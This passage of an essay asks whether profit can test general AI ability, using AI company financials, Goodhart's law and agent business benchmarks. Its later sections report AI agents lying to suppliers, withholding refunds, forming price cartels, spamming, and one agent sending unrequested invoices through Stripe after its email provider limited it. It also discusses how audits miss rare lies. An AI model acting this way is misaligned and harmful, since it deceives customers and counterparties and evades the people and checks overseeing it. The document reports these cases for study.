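|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
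| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating profit | about $2.2 billion | about $2.6 billion |

Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Revenue then grew by 47%, but the profit disappeared. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. If it had signed more long-term contracts earlier, it would probably have made a profit with the same models and customers.

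Another $2 billion of the expenses came from a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the operating loss becomes a profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted figures leave out both the charge and the shares the company gives its staff.

The net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company's notes can be exchanged for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the value of the notes rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss even though it has paid nobody anything. So if better models make investors value a company more highly, its net loss can increase.

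Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, $94 billion of it from this kind of adjustment. Subtracting the third quarter leaves a loss of about $81 billion for the first half. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months, and therefore calls it profitable.

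Anthropic's models improved during this period. It released new versions, and in November its Claude Fable 5.2 shared the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's operating profit fell while its adjusted profit rose. Two quarters can't establish a correlation between profit and capability either way, but anyone who wanted to use profit as a measure of the models would first have to choose between these two figures.

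OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. Its quarterly loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, by Landymore's figures, while its revenue rose by about half. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes these as adjusted losses, so the closest comparison is with Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.6 billion. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but a gap of over $13 billion in one quarter is far too large for that to explain. Yet weeks later their best models were at the top of the same index. The companies differ in their customers, as OpenAI has relied much more on consumers and started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February.

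A developer's profit also depends on how much it spends on future models. Suppose a company takes in $10 billion from a model that costs $6 billion to run, and spends $5 billion on training the next one. It loses $1 billion, but if it cancels the training, it makes $4 billion from the same model. Excluding research costs would make profit a better guide to the existing model, but it would still depend on prices.

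### How much of the value a seller keeps

In economics, value capture is the share of a product's value that its seller keeps as profit. In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

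Nordhaus inferred the 2.2% figure from how profits moved with productivity, and it is an average over the whole economy. A company with a strong lead or a good patent may keep far more of the value it creates. This range of possible shares makes a profit threshold hard to interpret. A profit of $100 billion would mean that a developer's models had created about $4.5 trillion in value if the developer kept 2.2% of it, but $200 billion if it kept 50%.

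Competition can reduce the share quickly. In this invented example, a model costs $2 to run for each task, and customers pick whichever model leaves them better off:

| Year | Value of a task to the customer | Value with a rival's model | Highest price the developer can charge | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | no rival | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $20 | $18 | $4 | $2 |
| 3 | $40 | $40 | $2 | $0 |

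In the second year the rival also has costs of $2 a task and is willing to sell at that price, which would leave its customers $16 better off per task. The developer has to match that, so it can charge at most $20 − $16, or $4. Its model is now twice as valuable, but its profit per task has fallen by three quarters. By the third year the model is worth four times as much as at the start but makes no profit.

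If running costs are equal, the profit per task in years 2 and 3 equals the developer's lead over its rival and doesn't depend on the model's absolute level of ability. The same was true of the identical agents competing for customers earlier, except that here the sellers are whole companies. Profit could therefore be a reasonable measure of how far ahead one developer is, provided costs are similar, but a market with two equally excellent models could be less profitable than a market with one mediocre model.

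The real accounts show signs of this. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Nolan, contract discounts and price reductions that came with new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. Without the lower prices, Anthropic might have broken even, though customers would also have used its models less.

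### Growth and breadth as alternatives

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical of AGI announcements even while his company's contract depended on one. On Patel's podcast in February 2025, he said that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was the world economy growing by 10% a year. It has recently grown by about 3% a year.

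Economic growth has two advantages over profit as a measure. It includes much of the value that customers keep, and it is harder for one company to manipulate than its own accounts. In the third year of the example above, the developer's profit would not reflect the value its customers gain, but economic statistics would include their higher output.

Economic growth is a poor test of generality. Steam engines and electricity raised growth a great deal without being intelligent. Slow adoption would delay the evidence, perhaps by decades, and it would be hard to tell which system had caused the growth. A 10% growth rate would be strong evidence that some technology had changed the economy, much as Suleyman's $1 million test was meant to show an effect on the world.

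The breadth of a developer's sales would be more informative than their size. Suppose one company earns $17 billion from programmers, and another earns $1 billion from each of 17 unrelated occupations. Their revenue is identical, but the second company's models are probably more general, since customers in 17 fields have found them worth paying for. This comparison works only if the second company's sales come from one model, not from 17 specialized models sold under a single brand.

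## Fraud, spam and other shortcuts that a profit score rewards

A profit test gives the same score to an agent that earns $100 by selling something useful and to one that earns it by sending a false invoice. Agents have tried dishonest methods in both simulated and real businesses, with very different results.

### Four ways a profit target can go wrong

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize.

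Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone won't get the best team. In a profit test, the agent with the highest profit was probably lucky as well as able. If profit and general ability have a correlation of 0.5, an agent whose profit is three standard deviations above average should have an expected ability only 1.5 standard deviations above average. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to handle, because a tester can use Bayes' rule to correct for it.

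In extremal Goodhart, a demanding target pushes the proxy outside the range where it was correlated with the goal. Among agents that turn $500 into a few thousand dollars, those that earn more may well be better shopkeepers. But ordinary shopkeeping rarely turns $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so many agents that manage it will have done something else, such as borrowing heavily or committing fraud.

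Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. More capable agents may tend to earn more, but an owner can also raise an agent's profit by giving it a list of loyal customers, which does not make it more capable.

Adversarial Goodhart means deliberately gaming a measure. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a small phone app. As the deadline approached, it paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. If the testers had bought the app, revenue would have risen, but the agent would still have lost money on them. A test that measures profit is therefore harder to fool in this way than one that measures users or revenue.

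The damage from targeting a measure depends on how large the measure's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure ever higher becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is enormous, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution.

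Fraud can produce very large differences in profit, because customer demand limits what an honest shop can earn, while a scam occasionally earns far more. Consider a hypothetical test of 900 honest agents and 100 that commit fraud. Ten of the fraudulent agents make $100,000 each. Profits for the other 90 follow the same bell curve as those of the honest agents, with an average of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. About 20 honest agents and 12 dishonest ones then make more than $14,000. If the tester raises the target to $20,000, only the ten successful frauds pass. If fraud takes less ability than running a shop, those ten are also less able than the honest agents that the higher target excludes.

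### Lies and price-fixing in simulated shops

In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, Andon Labs tells each model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. In some runs, including ones with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it told the models to "do whatever it takes" to maximize it. Some models lied under these instructions and others didn't, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation, although a model could reasonably treat the task like a game of poker, where players are supposed to bluff.

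Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, beat the other leading models. Claude World describes some of its methods. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from competitors, and got a 40% discount. It didn't pay a customer's $3.50 refund, and in its reasoning it treated "Refund Avoidance" as a way to save money. In Vending-Bench Arena, where models compete at the same location, it persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and Futurism quotes its reaction as "My pricing coordination worked!"

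The best-known contest took place in July 2026, between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models could email each other under human names. They could also complain to "management", which only ever sent the same automatic reply.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one scheme. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026) in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

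TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, over all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. The number of broken agreements is a strange measure of misconduct, because customers benefit when a price-fixing agreement ends, and making the agreements was worse than breaking them. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, and had noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law.

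According to TechFeed, Sol won the contest with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. The model that broke the most agreements therefore did not win, although Sol had proposed a price-fixing scheme and cheated on it. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both say that Opus 5 finished the contest with an average of $11,182, but Andon Labs' own leaderboard gives that figure as the model's average from running a machine alone.

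Refusing refunds made little difference to these results. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six games, and Sol paid $655. If both received similar complaints, Opus saved about $108 a game by refusing refunds, or 1.5% of its final balance.

Lying to suppliers can be worth much more. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. In the earlier example of a machine that sells ten cans a day at $2 and loses one sale for every 10 cents added to the price, this saving would raise the best possible profit from about $6.80 to $10 a day, a gain of over $1,100 a year.

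### Whether cheating explains the high scores

The balances below are from models running a machine alone. The conduct comes from both solo and Arena games.

| Model | Conduct | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented competing quotes and joined price cartels | $11,182 |
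| Claude Opus 4.7 | Invented quotes and paid no refunds | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers but refused to join cartels | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices to suppliers | $7,524 |

Most of these models cheated, but the one with the highest balance did not. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each worked alone, but it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. In Sources, Andon Labs' co-founder calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and says it won by offering lower prices.

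Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 made much less money than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 had stopped lying to suppliers, though it still fixed prices, and its honesty may partly explain why it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. But poor judgment also reduced its profit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

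Claude Fable 5 then went back to lying but still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time.

Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of cheating, because the models differ in many other ways. A better experiment would run one model many times with suppliers that believe false quotes, and the same number of times with suppliers that ignore them. The difference between the average balances would show how much of the model's profit came from false quotes.

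### Invoices that nobody asked for

In an August 2026 trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 of real money each, three days, and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and $12,431 in invoices for work that nobody had ordered, and they earned nothing.

Nearly all of the invoices came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It had set up a service that checked public software projects for problems and emailed free reports to their owners. When its email provider limited how much it could send, it paid for a second provider and sent another 113 emails before that provider blocked it. It then found that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, and used Stripe to send 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each to people who had not bought anything. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate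 sales action".

Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from online threads where people were looking for work, and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained on the same forum of getting about three emails a day. Grok also sent $81 in invoices and paid its own business $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue.

The false invoices might have brought in revenue if Bottleneck Labs hadn't stopped both agents and voided every invoice when it learned what they were doing. Qwen's 50 invoices averaged $247. If each recipient had a 2% chance of paying without checking, the chance of at least one payment would have been 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. One payment of average size would probably have made Qwen the most profitable of the seven agents, before the cost of running the models. The emails were much less likely to succeed, because spam may need millions of messages to make one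 sale.

Misconduct often accompanied high balances in the simulation but earned nothing in the real trial, partly because the simulated suppliers believed false quotes and the simulated management never acted. In the real trial, email providers blocked the agents, strangers complained publicly and supervisors shut the agents down. The difference in results is still weak evidence that cheating fails in real markets, because the agents that behaved better also earned nothing, as did most of the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, where doing nothing would have won. Three days may also be too short for lying to a supplier to increase profit, since the agent first needs customers.

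Financial pressure may make AI agents more likely to cheat. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. It found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and that the tools offering a way to recover were often harmful, such as dark-web activities. Making a profit test harder by cutting the budget or raising the target could therefore also strengthen the incentive to cheat.

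### Training a model to sell

The agents in these tests had a profit goal only in their instructions. A developer can also train a model on what sells. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product from an Amazon dataset, and 20 simulated customers chose the one they preferred. In the first training method, the model learned from the winning pitches and the reasoning behind them. In the second, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, and had GPT-4o check the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

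| Model and training | Share of contests won against the original | Misleading pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, customers' thoughts too | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, customers' thoughts too | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first method raised Llama's sales result by 6.3 points and its misleading pitches by 5.7%, while the second raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand.

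Increases this small can't explain much of the extra sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, those pitches would account for only 0.32 points of Llama's improvement under the second method, or about 5% of it. The rest presumably came from more persuasive writing, or from exaggerations too vague for the checker to count. People preferred this version of Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the improvement wasn't limited to simulated customers. Qwen's pitches became misleading more often, but its sales barely rose.

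In this experiment, dishonesty looks more like a side effect of training models to sell than the main cause of the higher sales. This weakens the hope that models will stay honest as long as lying isn't profitable. More important for the profit test, a few rounds of practice at writing advertisements raised sales, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models got better at anything else.

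### Harmful profit and uninformative profit

People object to dishonest profit because it harms others and because it is poor evidence of general intelligence, but a profit can have one of these faults without the other. An agent that holds an index fund in a good year harms nobody, yet its profit is almost no evidence of intelligence. An agent that ran an elaborate fraud, deceiving banks, auditors and customers for a year, would do great harm but might need a wide range of abilities.

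Defenders of the profit test can argue that a successful con artist has to understand people, keep a story consistent and change plans when someone becomes suspicious, so profit from fraud is still evidence of broad skill. The American founders who had been both "smart and illicit" as teenagers are consistent with this argument, since their earnings rose more than others' when they started incorporated businesses.

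Whether the reply works depends on how hard the victims are to deceive. Keeping a fraud going for a year takes a lot of planning and knowledge of people if victims check claims, warn each other and go to the police, but a single trick repeated often enough will do if nobody checks. Opus 5.5's false quotes were closer to a single trick. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, which a spreadsheet could do, and presented the results as a previous supplier's prices.

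The fairly difficult part of Sol's scheme in the July contest was convincing two rivals to keep their prices at $2.15, which took some understanding of what they wanted. But the money came from the trivial step of charging one cent less than them. For example, if three machines each sell ten bottles a day at $2.15, each makes a profit of $6.50. If one machine charges $2.14 instead and nearly all customers pick the cheapest, it sells nearly 30 bottles and makes nearly $19.20.

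Even price-fixing doesn't require general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms could only set prices and could not communicate, but they still learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price.

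The comparison with a simple script also applies to fraud. A script that sends false quotes might earn almost as much as the model, or it might fail as soon as a suspicious supplier asks a question.

### Rules against particular tactics

The easiest fix is to ban fraud, spam and price-fixing in the instructions, and this helps to some extent. TechRepublic cites a benchmark of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. However, El and Zou's models made more misleading claims after training, even with instructions to be truthful.

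A list of banned tactics covers only what the tester thought of. Qwen got around a limit on emails by having Stripe send its messages. A general rule against dishonesty covers more but leaves room for interpretation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

Stricter rules can also make an honest agent too cautious, and a tester may then mistake its caution for a lack of ability. This problem mostly affects agents that follow the rules, because the others ignore them.

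### Audits, refunds and fines

Rules matter more if someone checks whether agents follow them, but checking takes a lot of work. A model produces at least 60 million tokens, or roughly 45 million words, in one Vending-Bench run. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines, few enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand, which would be impossible with thousands of machines.

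An auditor can read a random sample instead. If an agent tells 60 separate lies and the auditor reads 5% of its messages, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If it tells only three, the chance is 14%. A sample therefore usually catches an agent that lies often but misses one that tells a few very profitable lies. AI reviewers can read every message, but they make mistakes.

The remaining misconduct may also be the hardest for auditors to detect. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it does.

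Deducting refunds is simpler. The tester subtracts every refund the agent owed, whether or not the agent paid it. This is easy in a simulation, because the program can record which products were faulty. With real customers, someone has to decide which complaints are justified. Judging by the July contest, the effect would be small, since Opus 5 would have lost only about $108 a game.

A fine removes the incentive to cheat only if the fine times the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain. If a lie is worth $1,100 and auditors catch 10% of such lies, the fine has to be at least $11,000, which is more than several of the leading models make in a year. A tester can impose a fine that large because a score can go below zero. But if the auditors also wrongly accuse one honest agent in fifty, the same fine ruins that agent's score.

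Charging for harm to outsiders requires someone to put a price on it. If each of Bottleneck Labs' 2,797 emails wasted ten seconds of a person's time, valued at $30 an hour, the emails did about $233 of harm. If each of Qwen's 50 invoices took 20 minutes to investigate, that adds another $500 at the same rate. Different assumptions could easily make these numbers ten times higher or lower. Much of the appeal of a profit test is that nobody has to judge the result, but charging for harm would require someone to judge how much harm was done.

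### Publishing the logs

Outsiders can use full logs to find misconduct that the tester missed and to see whether a profit came from varied work or from one trick. Bottleneck Labs published the logs of all seven agents.

Publishing the logs has drawbacks. The emails in a log can include private information about people who never agreed to take part, so someone has to remove it. Developers can also train new models on the logs and so optimize for the test more directly. Even a published description can affect results. As 新智元 points out, Fable 5.2 was partly right to flag bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers as possible parts of the test, because Andon Labs' public description mentions both. Publishing the logs only after a test is retired reduces the last two problems, but outsiders then have to wait to check the results.

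### Agents with scruples

Honest agents can still score lower after all these repairs. Suppose two equally skilled agents would each make $10,000 running a shop honestly, but one also tells the $1,100 lie and has a 10% chance of an $11,000 fine. The lie gains it nothing on average, but it still finishes ahead in nine runs out of ten. A tester who runs each agent once will therefore usually rank the dishonest one higher.

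Averaging many runs solves this problem if the chance of detection and the fine are right. It doesn't help with legal tactics that some agents refuse to use, such as pressuring a hesitant customer. An agent that refuses will earn less than an equally able one that doesn't, and no fine corrects the difference because nobody broke a rule.

In a simulation, the tester can make some of these tactics useless. Suppliers could ignore any quote that comes without a written offer, and customers who felt pressured could stop buying. An agent would then gain nothing from having fewer scruples, and differences in profit would depend more on ability. But the test would no longer show what an agent does when lying is profitable, which anyone planning to give the agent a real bank account would want to know. The tester would have to measure that separately.
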